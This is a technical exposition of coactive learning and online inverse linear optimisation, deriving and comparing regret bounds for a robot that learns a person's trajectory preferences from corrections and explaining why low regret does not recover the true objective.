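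The regret in any single round is at most 2R‖w⋆‖. Without slack, the theorem limits average regret to this worst case divided by α√T. Reducing the limit to a tenth of the worst case takes 100 rounds if α = 1, 400 if α = 0.5 and 10,000 if α = 0.1. People in Jain and colleagues' user study gave about five pieces of feedback per task, and after five rounds the limit is still at least 45% of the worst case. The theorem shows that a robot can't keep making large mistakes for ever, but it doesn't explain why the robots in that study learned so fast.

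### What the assumptions do

The second half of the proof depends on the score being linear, because otherwise the weight changes don't add up to the total improvement. If the person's real preferences are not linear in the features, the theorem still applies with any weights that roughly approximate them. Regret is then measured against this approximation, and any difference between it and the person's answers counts as slack. If features are missing, the average slack may never shrink to zero.

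The features must have bounded length, or a single correction could change the weights by any amount. The number of features does not appear in the bound, but it can increase R. Jain and colleagues' 219 features would give R = 14.8 if each could reach 1. If only one of them mattered, with a weight of 1, the bound would be 29.6/(α√T). For such cases, Shivaswamy and Joachims have a second algorithm that multiplies the weights by a factor instead of adding to them. Its bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features and would be about 11.3/(α√T) here, but it requires that no true weight is negative and that the number of rounds is known in advance.

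It matters less that the weights start at zero. If a manufacturer supplies initial weights w₁, the proof still works, with an extra term of at most 2‖w⋆‖‖w₁‖/(αT), which shrinks faster than the main term. Updating in batches has a larger effect. If a robot waits for k corrections before changing its weights, the limit on its average regret is √k times as large, although Shivaswamy and Joachims found that batches did much better than this in their experiments.

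Exact maximisation is harder on a real arm. The proof requires the robot to score its own proposal at least as high as the person's answer. Re-ranking satisfies this automatically, because the person picks from a list the robot has already sorted. But the list contains only the trajectories the planner sampled, and a physical correction can produce one the planner missed.

Suppose the robot in the example has reached the weights (0.4, 0.4), and on the next occasion its planner finds A and B but not C. A and B tie at 0.4, the robot proposes A, and the person moves the arm to C. The robot would have scored C at 0.56 and proposed it if the planner had found it, but the update still changes the weights to (0.1, 1.1). Next time, the planner finds all three, but the robot proposes B because the planner's earlier failure led it to replace weights that were good enough.

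The long-run harm from the planner's errors depends on their size. If the robot's proposal is never more than ε points below the best one by its own score, the squared length of the weights grows by at most 4R² + 2ε per round, and the bound on average regret still shrinks at the square-root rate. But longer weights also enlarge all the differences in score. If the planner's error is a fixed fraction δ of the weights' length, that length can grow in proportion to T, and the bound gains a term δ‖w⋆‖/α that doesn't shrink as T grows.

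Jain and colleagues tested an extreme version on grocery tasks by offering users five random trajectories instead of the top-ranked ones. The robot still learned, but more slowly than with the other two kinds of re-ranking. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, consider solvers that find only local optima. They must still assume that the learner prefers its own solution to the person's final one. They also bound a different quantity, the effort the person spends making the improvements, and for one of their algorithms the total effort never exceeds a constant.

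The remaining assumption is that the person keeps improving the trajectory whenever it can be improved. Suppose someone corrects A to B and then decides that B is good enough. The robot's weights stay at (−1, 1), it proposes B every time, and each round has a regret of 0.1. The slack term in the bound is also 0.1 per round while the person accepts B, for any α.

Random errors can have the same effect. Suppose a person ignores the robot's proposal and picks afresh from A, B and C in every round, following the Boltzmann model with β = 10. They choose B about 27% of the time, so their choices fall 0.027 points short of the best on average. The average weight change over T rounds is w_T₊₁/T, and its length is at most 2R/√T. The average features of the robot's proposals therefore approach those of the person's answers, and the robot's average regret approaches 0.027 as well. In effect, the robot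 learns to make the person's mistakes as often as the person does. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) bounds regret against the person's actual choices and treats the shortfall of those choices from the best as a separate quantity.

### Why a low average can hide a bad round

A low average regret limits how often large mistakes can happen, but not when they happen. With α = 1 and no slack, the theorem allows total regret over 10,000 rounds to equal the regret from 100 mistakes of the worst possible size. The inequality would still hold if all 100 mistakes came in the last 100 rounds.

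The robot in the example has weights of (0.4, 0.4) and an average regret of 0.012 after 100 rounds. Suppose round 101 uses a different table with only two possible trajectories, with features (1, 0) and (0, 0.8). The person scores them at 1 and 1.6, but the robot scores them at 0.4 and 0.32, so it proposes the first and its regret for the round is 0.6. That is half its total regret from the first 100 rounds, but it raises the average only to 0.018.

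If tasks arrive at random from a fixed distribution, weights saved from a randomly chosen round have the same expected regret on a new task as the robot had on average over all rounds. Tasks in homes don't arrive this way, though, and moving the robot to another kitchen changes the distribution.

Average regret can go to zero while total regret grows without bound. For example, if total regret over T rounds is √T, the average is 1/√T. In *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) object to guarantees on average regret for this reason and look for bounds on the total instead.

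Large mistakes may also matter out of proportion to their size. Tilting the cup slightly does no harm, but tipping it over ruins the laptop. Shivaswamy and Joachims handle this with a version of the algorithm for convex losses, which can grow faster than the shortfall in score. This version takes smaller steps over time and keeps the weights inside a fixed region. Average loss still approaches its minimum at the square-root rate, but good answers no longer make up for bad ones, because the bound counts only positive slack. The bound also still applies only to an average, so it doesn't rule out a single disaster late in the robot's life.

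### No algorithm can do better in general

Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that the square-root rate is the best possible if nothing limits the number of features. Their construction has T rounds and T features, and each round involves only one feature, which is new to that round. The robot has two options, one with a value of +1 on that feature and one with −1. It doesn't know the sign of the feature's weight, so it has to guess.

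The proof chooses the true weights after the robot has made all its guesses, so that every guess is wrong. Each weight has size 1/√T, so the weight vector has length 1. The person always answers with the better option, so α = 1 and there is no slack. The regret in each round is 2/√T, so the average regret is also 2/√T. This equals the upper bound for R = 1 and ‖w⋆‖ = 1, so the bound can't be improved in this case, even by a constant factor.

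The feedback in this construction is perfect, but it always comes too late. Learning that the person wants distance from the laptop doesn't help if the next task is about a flower vase, the one after that is about a knife, and no object ever comes up again. A real robot has a fixed number of features, so it eventually runs out of new ones. With 219 features, the construction forces a total regret of about 30 in the first 219 rounds and forces no more after that.

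Algorithms can therefore do much better over long periods if the features are fixed. In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) keep total regret below 13√d for d features, however many rounds there are. Their bound holds if the person always chooses the best option and the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1.

### Extending the guarantee to other kinds of correction

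The theorem above applies only when the person answers with a complete trajectory. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) wanted a similar guarantee for other reactions, such as choosing between two options or telling a robot to avoid doors, in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*. Their meta-algorithm, which works with many learning algorithms, turns each piece of feedback into a pseudo-loss that assigns a penalty to every action the robot could have taken. After "avoid doors", for instance, actions that go near a door get a high penalty and the others get none. The robot never sees the true loss, which reflects what the person wants.

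Two assumptions connect the pseudo-loss to the true loss. First, switching from the robot's action to the action with the lowest pseudo-loss must reduce the pseudo-loss by at least as much as it reduces the true loss. Designers can usually arrange this by making the penalties large. Second, the same switch must close at least a fraction α of the true gap, which is the alpha-informative condition again.

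The pseudo-loss is hard to minimise directly because the robot's action jumps as its weights change. Schmittle and colleagues replace the pseudo-loss with a convex function of the weights that is never smaller than it. Any standard online learning algorithm can keep the total of this function within about √T of what the best fixed weights would achieve. If some fixed weights achieve a total near zero, the robot's total pseudo-loss is at most about √T, and by the two assumptions its total regret is at most about √T/α. Dividing by T gives the same rate for average regret as in coactive learning.

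The condition that some fixed weights do almost perfectly is strong, and coactive learning can violate it. Schmittle and colleagues express coactive feedback as a pseudo-loss of 0 for the person's answer and 1 for everything else. A gradient step on the convex replacement gives exactly the perceptron update. But even the best fixed weights may have a total loss that grows in proportion to T, in which case the general argument gives no useful bound. Schmittle and colleagues' framework therefore covers the coactive learning algorithm, but to recover the square-root rate they return to Shivaswamy and Joachims's proof.

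The experiments used a simulated model racecar that had to follow paths through three homes, choosing among 64 short trajectories at each step. The teachers were programs written to keep the car away from doors, stairs or chairs, so the researchers could compute the true loss. In the home where the teacher steered the car away from doors, the loss came close to zero within 5,000 steps for all three kinds of feedback: the teacher's preferred action, a choice between two actions, and rough instructions about objects. Showing the preferred action took the fewest corrections in every home, while the order of the other two varied.

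In the other two homes, the loss levelled off around 20. Schmittle and colleagues attribute this to the teachers, who corrected the car only when the loss exceeded a threshold that was too high. Lowering the threshold in one of these homes led to more corrections and a lower loss. With a high threshold, the car followed its path and adjusted little for the stairs and chairs.

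## Sharper regret bounds when the person's choices are optimal

The coactive theorem limits total regret over T rounds to a multiple of √T. No algorithm can beat that rate if the number of features is unlimited, but a robot has a fixed number. Since 2017 researchers have studied a version of the problem in which the person always answers with the best available option. The latest result, from Gupta and colleagues in October 2026, is a finite limit on total regret.

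This problem is called online inverse linear optimisation. In each round the learner guesses the weights, sees a set of options and proposes the one that scores highest under its guess. It then observes the option that scores highest under the true weights, but not any scores. For a robot, the options are the feature vectors of the trajectories available in one context. The person's answer makes up the whole difference in true score between the proposal and the best option, so this is coactive learning with α = 1 and no slack. A re-ranking screen fits if the person watches all five trajectories and clicks on the best, although regret then compares the robot's choice only with the best of those five.

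### Splitting the error in two

Let wₜ be the learner's guess, w⋆ the true weights, and Δₜ the features of the person's choice minus those of the learner's proposal. Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, the full version of a 2017 conference paper, add up two quantities:

solution error = w⋆ · Δₜ

objective error = −wₜ · Δₜ

The solution error is the regret of the round. The objective error is the amount by which the person's choice scores below the learner's proposal under the learner's guess wₜ. It differs from the weight error because it compares scores rather than weights. Neither the solution error nor the objective error can be negative, since the person's choice is the best option under w⋆ and the proposal is the best under wₜ. Any upper bound on their sum therefore also bounds the regret.

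In the three-trajectory example, a robot with weights (3, 1) proposes A and the person answers with C, so Δₜ = (−0.3, 0.7). The solution error is 1.1, the objective error is 0.2, and their sum is 1.3.

The total error equals (w⋆ − wₜ) · Δₜ, which is easier to bound than the regret alone. If the loss for guessing w in round t is −w · Δₜ, the total error is the loss for the learner's guess minus the loss for guessing w⋆. Standard online learning methods keep the sum of these differences small for every fixed vector, including w⋆, without needing to know w⋆.

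### The square-root rate from gradient descent

Online gradient descent is one such method. Here it amounts to the perceptron update with a learning rate η, followed by a move to the nearest point of a convex region known to contain w⋆. That last move can't take the guess further from w⋆. If eₜ is the total error in round t, expanding the square gives

‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w⋆‖² − 2η eₜ + η²‖Δₜ‖²

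A large error brings the guess closer to the true weights, but each step can also overshoot, which is what the last term allows for. Let L be the diameter of the region and K the largest distance between the feature vectors of two options. Summing over all rounds gives

2η Σ eₜ ≤ L² + η²K²T

and choosing η = L/(K√T) makes the total error at most LK√T. If nobody knows T in advance, a step size of L/(K√t) in round t raises the limit by half. Bärmann and colleagues state the result as an average, 3LK/(2√T).

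In another simulation, shoppers chose among 1,000 goods on a budget. With a fixed step size, the average total error fell from 0.26 after 10 rounds to 0.03 after 100 and below 0.01 after 1,000.

The √T comes entirely from the overshoot terms, which add up to η²K²T because every update uses the same step size η. Faster methods take shorter steps in directions where past choices have already provided information.

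### Logarithmic rates

Because the total error is never negative, (w⋆ − wₜ) · Δₜ ≥ 0. The true weights must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the learner's guess. Gradient descent uses this fact once and forgets it, whereas a cutting-plane method keeps all such inequalities and guesses a central point of the region that remains. (Cutting planes for robot corrections come up again in a later section.)

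Gollapudi and colleagues studied this approach in 2021 under the name contextual recommendation. Their learner guesses the centre of gravity, because any plane through it leaves at most 63% of a convex region's volume on either side. A shrinking volume does not guarantee small errors, since the region can become very thin and stay long. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) explain in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* that the method avoids this problem by padding the region with a ball of radius 1/T. Mistakes that each add less than 1/T to the regret total at most 1 over all T rounds. Every larger mistake shrinks the padded volume by a constant factor, and this volume can't fall below that of the padding, which is about 1/Tᵈ of the original for d features. The learner can therefore make only about d ln T larger mistakes, and total regret is of the same order. Besbes and colleagues had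 independently reached a regret bound of order d⁴ ln T with a different central point.

Gollapudi and colleagues gave a second method, based on ellipsoids, whose regret bound does not depend on T. The bound is exponential in d ln d, where d is the number of features. With ten features, it is 10 billion if the unstated constant in the exponent is 1.

Finding a centre of gravity is also slow. Sakaue and colleagues estimate at least d⁵T³ operations per round, or about 5 × 10²⁰ for 219 features and 1,000 rounds. Their own method reaches d ln T at a cost per round that does not depend on T. It is an online Newton step, which adapts its step length to each direction, and its guarantee has the form

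Σ eₜ ≤ (constant × d ln T)/η + η Σ eₜ²

If no single error exceeds B, then eₜ² ≤ B eₜ. Setting η = 1/(5B) makes the last term at most a fifth of the left-hand side, so the learner's total error is at most a multiple of B d ln T.

### Finite regret for special sets of options

Regret can stop growing if the best option always beats the alternatives by a clear margin. Scale w⋆ and each perceptron correction to length 1, and suppose each alternative falls short of the best option by at least γ times the distance between their feature vectors. By the coactive proof, the weights are at most √M long after M wrong proposals. Each correction adds at least γ in the direction of w⋆, so γM ≤ √M, and the robot can make at most 1/γ² wrong proposals. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) lists a 2025 regret bound of the same order.

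In the three-trajectory example, γ is 0.059 because B is nearly as good as C, and the limit is 290 wrong proposals, though the robot made only two. If trajectories vary continuously, there may be no gap, since a small move away from a smooth optimum barely lowers a trajectory's value. Oki and Sakaue point out that curved sets of options make the problem trivial, because one exactly optimal choice reveals the direction of the true weights, though nobody pushes a robot arm precisely enough to make such a choice.

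Oki and Sakaue obtained finite regret in February 2026 for M-convex sets, which are sets of whole-number vectors with an exchange property. For example, the ways to pack exactly three of ten objects form such a set. Each object has a weight, and a selection is best exactly when no swap of one object for another improves it. If the person packs the cup and leaves the plate when either would have fitted, the learner can infer that the cup has the higher weight. Every wrong proposal reveals the order of at least one new pair, and ten objects form 45 pairs, so the learner can make at most 45 wrong proposals.

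Guessing the centre of gravity of the weights that fit the known pairs lowers this limit to about 33. Each wrong proposal removes at least 37% of the volume, and what remains always contains one of the d! equal pieces that correspond to the possible orderings, so the general limit is of order d ln d. If the person's answers are wrong in C rounds, the answers may contradict each other by placing the cup above the plate and the plate above the cup. The learner then discards everything and starts again, which keeps regret within order (C + 1) d ln d even if C isn't given in advance.

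Few sets of trajectories have this structure. Going from A to C gives up 0.3 of clearance for 0.7 of uprightness, so knowing which weight is larger isn't enough.

### How total regret stops growing for any set of options

In September 2026, Cai and colleagues removed the logarithm from the regret bound for arbitrary options. Their algorithm needs about d² operations per round, in addition to those needed to find the proposal. Assume that all feature vectors and the true weights have length at most 1. Let vₜ be Δₜ scaled to length 1, and let rₜ = (w⋆ − wₜ) · vₜ. Since Δₜ has length at most 2, the regret in a round is at most 2rₜ.

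The learner keeps a matrix H, initially the identity, that records how much it has learned in each direction. After each wrong proposal it stretches H along vₜ and then moves its guess:

sₜ² = vₜ · H⁻¹vₜ

new H = H + (τ/sₜ) vₜvₜᵀ

new w = w + η (new H)⁻¹vₜ

The inverse of H makes steps long in unexplored directions and short in familiar ones.

The proof follows the squared distance D² between the guess and the true weights, but measures it with H, so that errors in familiar directions count for more. Moving the guess reduces D² by 2ηrₜ, apart from an overshoot of at most η²sₜ². Stretching H increases D² by (τ/sₜ)rₜ², which is at most τDrₜ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The constants keep τD below η, so the stretch cancels at most half of the reduction:

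new D² ≤ D² − ηrₜ + η²sₜ²

Summing over all rounds gives Σ rₜ ≤ 1/η + η Σ sₜ². Gradient descent satisfies a similar inequality in which every sₜ is 1. With a single feature, H is a number and sₜ² = 1/H, so different ways of stretching it are easy to compare.

| New value of H | sₜ² in round t | Sum of sₜ² over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| H (no stretching) | 1 | T |
| H + τ | about 1/(τt) | about (ln T)/τ |
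| H + τ√H | about 4/(τ²t²) for large t | at most about 2/τ |

The last row is Cai and colleagues' rule. Dividing the stretch by sₜ makes H grow like t² instead of t, and the sum of 1/t² is finite. For d features, Cai and colleagues use the trace of H^(−1/2), which is the sum of one over the square root of each eigenvalue of H. This trace starts at d, can't become negative, and falls by at least τsₜ²/4 per round, so Σ sₜ² is at most 4d/τ. With τ = 1/(6d) and η = 1/(2√3 d), Σ rₜ is at most 6√3 d, and total regret stays below 21d for any number of rounds.

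The stretches have to be small because they are permanent. If they were much larger and every answer pointed the same way, each step could be 8/9 as long as the one before. The guess would never travel further than nine times its first step, and might stop short of the true weights. Gupta and colleagues cancel a stretch once the guess has moved far enough from where the learner made it. This allows larger stretches and lowers the limit to 12.75√d. AI systems built on Google's Gemini models found both proofs.

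### What the rates are worth

The table gives the order of each limit, or its value where the constants are known, for d features and lengths of at most 1.

| Result | Limit on total regret | Restriction or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues, 2017 | √T | grows fastest with T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, 2021 | d ln T | very slow for large T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, 2021 | exponential in d ln d | useless beyond a few features |
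| Sakaue and colleagues, 2025 | d ln T | still grows with T |
| Oki and Sakaue, February 2026 | d ln d | M-convex sets only |
| Cai and colleagues, September 2026 | 21d | above the optimal order, √d |
| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | 12.75√d | computation grows slowly with T |

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) was the first paper to reach a regret bound of order √d, a few weeks before Gupta and colleagues. Its learner chooses at random, may propose options that are not the best under any guess at the weights, and is not known to run in polynomial time. The bound has a constant of 2²¹, so with d = 219 features it is about 31 million.

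No learner can guarantee regret of a lower order than √d. The construction in the previous section, with a new feature in every round, forces an expected total regret of at least √d even if the learner guesses at random. Sakaue and colleagues state their lower bound as Bd/4, which looks larger because their options can be longer than 1. If the options in their construction have length 1, B is 4/√d and the bound is again √d.

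For a robot with 219 features, Gupta and colleagues' regret limit is about 189. The coactive limit, 2√T, stays below 189 for the first 8,900 rounds and below Cai and colleagues' limit for about five million. The newer theorems therefore explain the fast learning of Jain and colleagues' robots no better than the older coactive theorem does.

The finite limits help with a weakness of average regret. A robot whose total regret is at most 189 points can make at most 1,890 mistakes that each lose 0.1 points or more in its lifetime, even if its owner keeps moving it to new kitchens. One of these mistakes could still come very late, and there could be infinitely many smaller ones, as long as their losses add up to a finite amount.

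### Choices that are not optimal

The newest algorithms don't need the person's answers to be optimal. Cai and colleagues point out that their proof uses optimality only to show that the solution error is not negative, which holds as long as each answer is at least as good as the robot's proposal. If the answers are not optimal, the theorem compares the robot's proposals with those answers rather than with the best options. The same holds for Gupta and colleagues' algorithm.

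Combining this with the α-informative condition also gives a finite limit for coactive learning. Dividing by α, as in the coactive proof, limits total regret against the best trajectories to 12.75√d/α. Partial improvements are enough for a finite limit, though optimal choices give a better constant.

Answers that make the trajectory worse add to the regret. If the inequality (w⋆ − wₜ) · vₜ ≥ 0 fails by a total of C over all rounds, Cai and colleagues get a regret bound of order d + C, but they need to know an upper bound on C to set the step size. Gupta and colleagues get a bound of order √d + C without knowing anything about C.

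Sakaue and colleagues instead add up how far each of the person's choices falls short of the best option. If the total is S, the algorithm's regret against the person's choices is of order d ln T + √(S d ln T). They achieve this without knowing S by running about ln T copies of the Newton method with different learning rates. The random chooser in the previous section falls 0.027 points short on average, so S is about 0.027T. Regret against that person's choices then grows only slightly faster than √T, but regret against the best options includes S itself. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because no algorithm could learn what the person wanted if they gave the same uninformative answer every time.

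### Preferences that drift

All these limits assume that w⋆ stays the same, but people change their minds. The gradient descent proof needs only one extra term to allow for this. Let V be the total distance the true weights move over T rounds. When they move by a distance δ, the squared distance from the guess grows by at most 2Lδ, so

2η Σ eₜ ≤ L² + 2LV + η²K²T

With the same step size as before, the total error is at most K(L + V)√T. Bärmann and colleagues derive a bound of the same order. The average error still goes to zero if V grows more slowly than √T. One complete change of mind adds at most L to V, so it at most doubles the bound.

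Steady drift is harder to handle. If the weights move by 0.01 every round and L = K = 2, even the best fixed step size guarantees only that the average error is at most about 0.4.

A method that learns fast from a consistent person may adapt poorly to one whose preferences change. In Cai and colleagues' algorithm, the finite sum of sₜ² also limits how far the guess can ever move. They note that false answers could use up this distance, after which the learner might keep losing points forever even if all later answers were honest. A person whose preferences change after years of consistent answers could cause the same problem by accident.

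Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, proves a bound of order √T(1 + V) for drifting preferences in resource allocation, where the costs need not be linear. The loss measures how badly an observed decision violates the optimality conditions under the current guess. It is closer to the objective error than to the solution error, so a low loss does not show that the learner's own decisions would score well.

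### What a push does to the assumptions

A physical correction usually improves a trajectory without making it optimal, and the factor 1/α accounts for this. A more serious problem arises when the correction produces a trajectory that the robot's planner missed. For example, the robot with weights (0.4, 0.4) proposed A, and the person moved the arm to C. The solution error is still 1.1, but the objective error is −0.16 because C is better than A under the robot's own weights. Their sum is 0.94, which is less than the regret it was supposed to bound.

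The theory also assumes that the learner sees the person's choice exactly, but after a push the robot can only reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is still better than the robot's proposal, the error only lowers α. If it is worse, because the person tilted the cup by accident or because the push was the first of several that make up one correction, the error can add to C.

If the person settles for B, as in the previous section, regret against the person's answers is zero. Bounds on this regret therefore hold even though the robot loses 0.1 points every round against the best trajectory.

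## Why low regret does not show that the objective was learned

The regret bounds limit how much the robot loses on the tasks it faces, but not how far its weights are from the true ones. In the three-trajectory example, the coactive robot stops learning at weights of (0.4, 0.4), which point in a different direction from the person's weights of (1, 2). From then on it proposes C and has no regret.

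Many other weights would do equally well. If we write them as (1, t), t is the value of one unit of uprightness in units of clearance. C is the best trajectory for every t between 3/7 and 7/3, the range of 0.43 to 2.33 found earlier. Every robot with t in that range chooses C at this table, including one that values uprightness less than half as much as clearance. With all weights scaled to length one, the weights of the robot in the example are 0.32 from the true weights. A robot with t just above 3/7 would have weights 0.69 away and still have no regret.

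### A second table

The robot now moves to another table with two possible trajectories.

| Trajectory | Features (clearance, uprightness) | Robot's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 1 |
| E | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.32 | 1.4 |

The robot picks D and its regret is 0.4. Going from D to E gives up 0.8 of clearance for 0.6 of uprightness, which is worthwhile if t is above 4/3. The person's t is 2 and the robot's is 1, so the person prefers E and the robot prefers D. They would agree on any pair of trajectories whose break-even t is outside the range from 1 to 2. If the feature differences pointed in random directions, the robot would choose wrongly in about 10% of pairs, so it could work in several kitchens before anybody noticed a problem.

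Correcting the mistake also disrupts what the robot already did well. If the person answers D with E, the perceptron update changes the weights to (−0.4, 1). Back at the first table, the robot now proposes B. The person answers with C, and the weights become (0.3, 0.7), under which B and C tie. The robot proposes B again because it comes first in the list. The person answers with C again, the weights become (1, 0.4), and the robot proposes A. One more answer of C gives (0.7, 1.1), and the robot is then right at both tables. Adding the second table has added 1.7 points of regret, more than the robot incurred in learning the first one, although every answer was the best possible. The weight error has fallen from 0.32 to 0.10, but t is now 1.57, and a third table could expose the remaining difference.

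### Weight error limits regret, but not the reverse

Let y⋆ be the best trajectory in some context and y the one the robot chooses with weights w. Regret is at most the total error from the previous section, because the objective error can't be negative:

regret = w⋆ · [φ(x, y⋆) − φ(x, y)] ≤ (w⋆ − w) · [φ(x, y⋆) − φ(x, y)] ≤ 2R ‖w⋆ − w‖

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with R again the maximum length of a feature vector. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the robot's choice, so the inequality holds for whichever positive multiple of w is closest to w⋆. So if suitably scaled weights converge to the true ones, regret goes to zero in every round and every context, even in a kitchen the robot has never seen, which is a much stronger result than low average regret.

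Low regret does not imply low weight error, since the robot at the first table has a weight error of 0.32 and never has any regret. Weight error can, however, be measured as the regret in the worst context that could arise, whereas average regret covers only the contexts that have arisen. The multiple of the robot's weights (1, 1) closest to the person's weights (1, 2) is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of 0.71. If two trajectories are one unit apart in feature space, as D and E are, the inequality limits regret to 0.71. Regret can reach this limit when the second trajectory has 0.71 less clearance and 0.71 more uprightness than the first. The robot then scores the two equally and may pick the first, which is 0.71 points worse for the person.

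### Where the ambiguity comes from

Five different causes can leave several objectives equally consistent with a person's feedback.

| Cause | Objectives that fit equally well | What removes the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | (1, 2) and (10, 20) | fixing the length of the weights |
| A feature that never differs between options | any weight on distance from a vase, if no table has a vase | a table with a vase |
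| Features that move together | concern for a laptop, or for the notebook lying next to it | a table where the two lie apart |
| Too few contexts | (1, t) for every t between 3/7 and 7/3 | tables with other exchange rates |
| Feedback that stops | any weights whose proposals the person accepts | contexts where the robot errs, or direct questions |

Normalising the weights to a fixed length removes only two ambiguities. One is rescaling, which is harmless. The other is the trivial solution in which all weights are zero, so all trajectories tie and any choice is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives both as elementary reasons why behaviour cannot reveal an objective exactly.

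The vase is different because the perceptron adds feature differences to its weights, so a feature that never differs between options keeps its starting weight, whether that was zero or a manufacturer's guess. Bärmann and colleagues give an extreme case in which the true weights are (0, 1) and every option has a value of zero on the first feature. A learner that guesses (1 − ε, ε) always chooses optimally for any positive ε. When ε is very small, the guess puts almost all the weight on the wrong feature and is nearly as far from the true weights as two normalised weight vectors can be.

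When features move together, a robot can have no regret and still have the wrong weights. Suppose a notebook lies beside the laptop, so that every trajectory has the same clearance from both. The person cares about the laptop but not the notebook, and the true weights for laptop, notebook and uprightness are (1, 0, 2). From the same answers as before, the perceptron learns (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and proposes C, with no regret. Then somebody moves the notebook to the other end of the table. The robot can now carry the coffee level over the laptop, with features (0, 1, 1), or level over the notebook, with features (0.9, 0, 1). It scores these trajectories at 0.8 and 0.76, so it goes over the laptop. The person's true weights score them at 2 and 2.9, so the robot has chosen the worse one.

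A few contexts leave a range of possible weights even when the features are independent, but each new context can narrow it. The second table narrows the range for t from between 3/7 and 7/3 to between 4/3 and 7/3. If someone could design each new table so that its exchange rate lay exactly in the middle of the remaining range, seven more tables would locate t to within 0.01.

Those tables help only if the person reacts. Someone who tolerates losses of up to 0.5 would accept D at the second table, and the robot would learn nothing there. The perceptron also does not use the information in an acceptance. If the person would have corrected anything worse than C, their acceptance shows that t lies between 3/7 and 7/3.

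### What the coactive theorem proves

Jain and colleagues write that their score function "theoretically converges to user's hidden function" even with suboptimal feedback. Jin and colleagues reject the idea that the regret bound implies such convergence, and report a pendulum simulation in which the learned weights settled on the wrong values while regret vanished. Bärmann and colleagues similarly call it "overly ambitious" to demand that their own algorithms' guesses converge to the true objective.

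Jin and colleagues are right about the theorem, because Jain and colleagues state the bound for any true weights. In the three-trajectory example, C is the best answer for people with weights (1, 2), (1, 1) or (1, 0.5). All of them would give the same feedback, so the theorem guarantees low regret for all of them and can't identify which of these weights a particular person has.

The claim would be closer to the truth with an extra assumption about the contexts. Suppose each round brings two trajectories that differ by one unit in a random direction, there are two features, and the person always answers with the better trajectory. If θ is the angle between the robot's weights and the true ones, the expected regret in a round is ‖w⋆‖(1 − cos θ)/π. With both vectors scaled to length one, the squared weight error is 2(1 − cos θ), so

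expected regret = ‖w⋆‖ × (weight error)² / 2π

Vanishing regret now implies that the weight error vanishes in most rounds, because every wrong direction keeps causing mistakes. But convergence may be very slow, since a small weight error causes an even smaller regret. Under these assumptions, the coactive proof limits average regret to ‖w⋆‖/√T. This bound guarantees a typical weight error of 0.1 only after about 400,000 rounds, and 0.01 only after about four billion. The robot will probably learn faster, but the theorem provides no evidence that it does.

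A robot can also learn to imitate a person's choices without learning why they make them. Bärmann and colleagues consider cases in which the best option always beats every other option by at least a fixed margin. Each wrong choice then adds at least that margin to the regret, so low average regret means that the learner picks exactly what the expert would pick in almost every round. Many different sets of weights could produce those choices, and low regret does not show which set is the true one.

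### Learning the objective by choosing the tasks

The most detailed results on when an objective can be recovered come from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. The setting is usually a Markov decision process, where an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The robot's trajectory score corresponds to the sum of these rewards.

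*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that performs many tasks for the same person. Each task has a known reward, such as one for parking a car in a gap. The person also has intrinsic preferences, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars, which stay the same across tasks and which the agent doesn't know. The person always acts optimally for the sum of the task reward and these preferences.

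Two intrinsic rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in all possible tasks if and only if they differ by a constant added to every state. To prove the "only if", Amin and colleagues pick a task whose known reward cancels one of the two candidates. Every behaviour is then equally good under that candidate, while under the other, some states are still worth more than others. Doubling the intrinsic reward would not affect the optimal behaviour if it were the only reward, but it can here, because the intrinsic reward then counts for more relative to the known one.

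If the agent can design the tasks, it can find the intrinsic reward quickly. In every state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth zero. The agent adds a known bonus for staying. If the person stays, the sum of the bonus and the intrinsic reward is at least zero, and if they leave, it is at most zero. The agent then adjusts the bonus and asks for another demonstration, performing a binary search in all states at once. For rewards between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations bring every error below 0.001, regardless of the number of states.

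A household robot can't rearrange a kitchen at will or offer its owner a known number of points for accepting a tilted cup. Amin and colleagues therefore also analyse a setting in which the agent has no control over its tasks. The person gives a demonstration only if the agent's behaviour loses more than ε, and the agent can make at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) such mistakes for d features. With two features and ε = 0.1, the limit is 48 mistakes. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent ever finds the intrinsic reward. If the same task repeats for ever, the agent copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and learns nothing more.

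They do prove a converse to the inequality above. If no possible task could make the agent lose more than ε, its estimate of each weight is within ε of the truth. This condition covers all possible tasks, not just the ones that occurred, and an agent that doesn't choose its tasks can't bring it about.

Between these extremes, the available trajectories may be fixed while the agent chooses only the bonuses. How much it can learn then depends on how much the trajectories vary in the direction where they vary least. Amin and colleagues call this the spread. They compute it by subtracting the average feature vector from each trajectory's feature vector and taking the smallest singular value of the resulting matrix. With a suitable sequence of bonuses, the error in each weight falls to ε√((K − 1)/2) divided by the spread, where K is the number of trajectories.

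When scaled to fit the theorem, trajectories A, B and C have a spread of only 0.16, because they differ a lot in how they balance clearance against uprightness but little in the total of the two. The error can therefore be six times the tolerance ε. When the notebook is beside the laptop, the spread is zero, and no sequence of bonuses separates the two weights.

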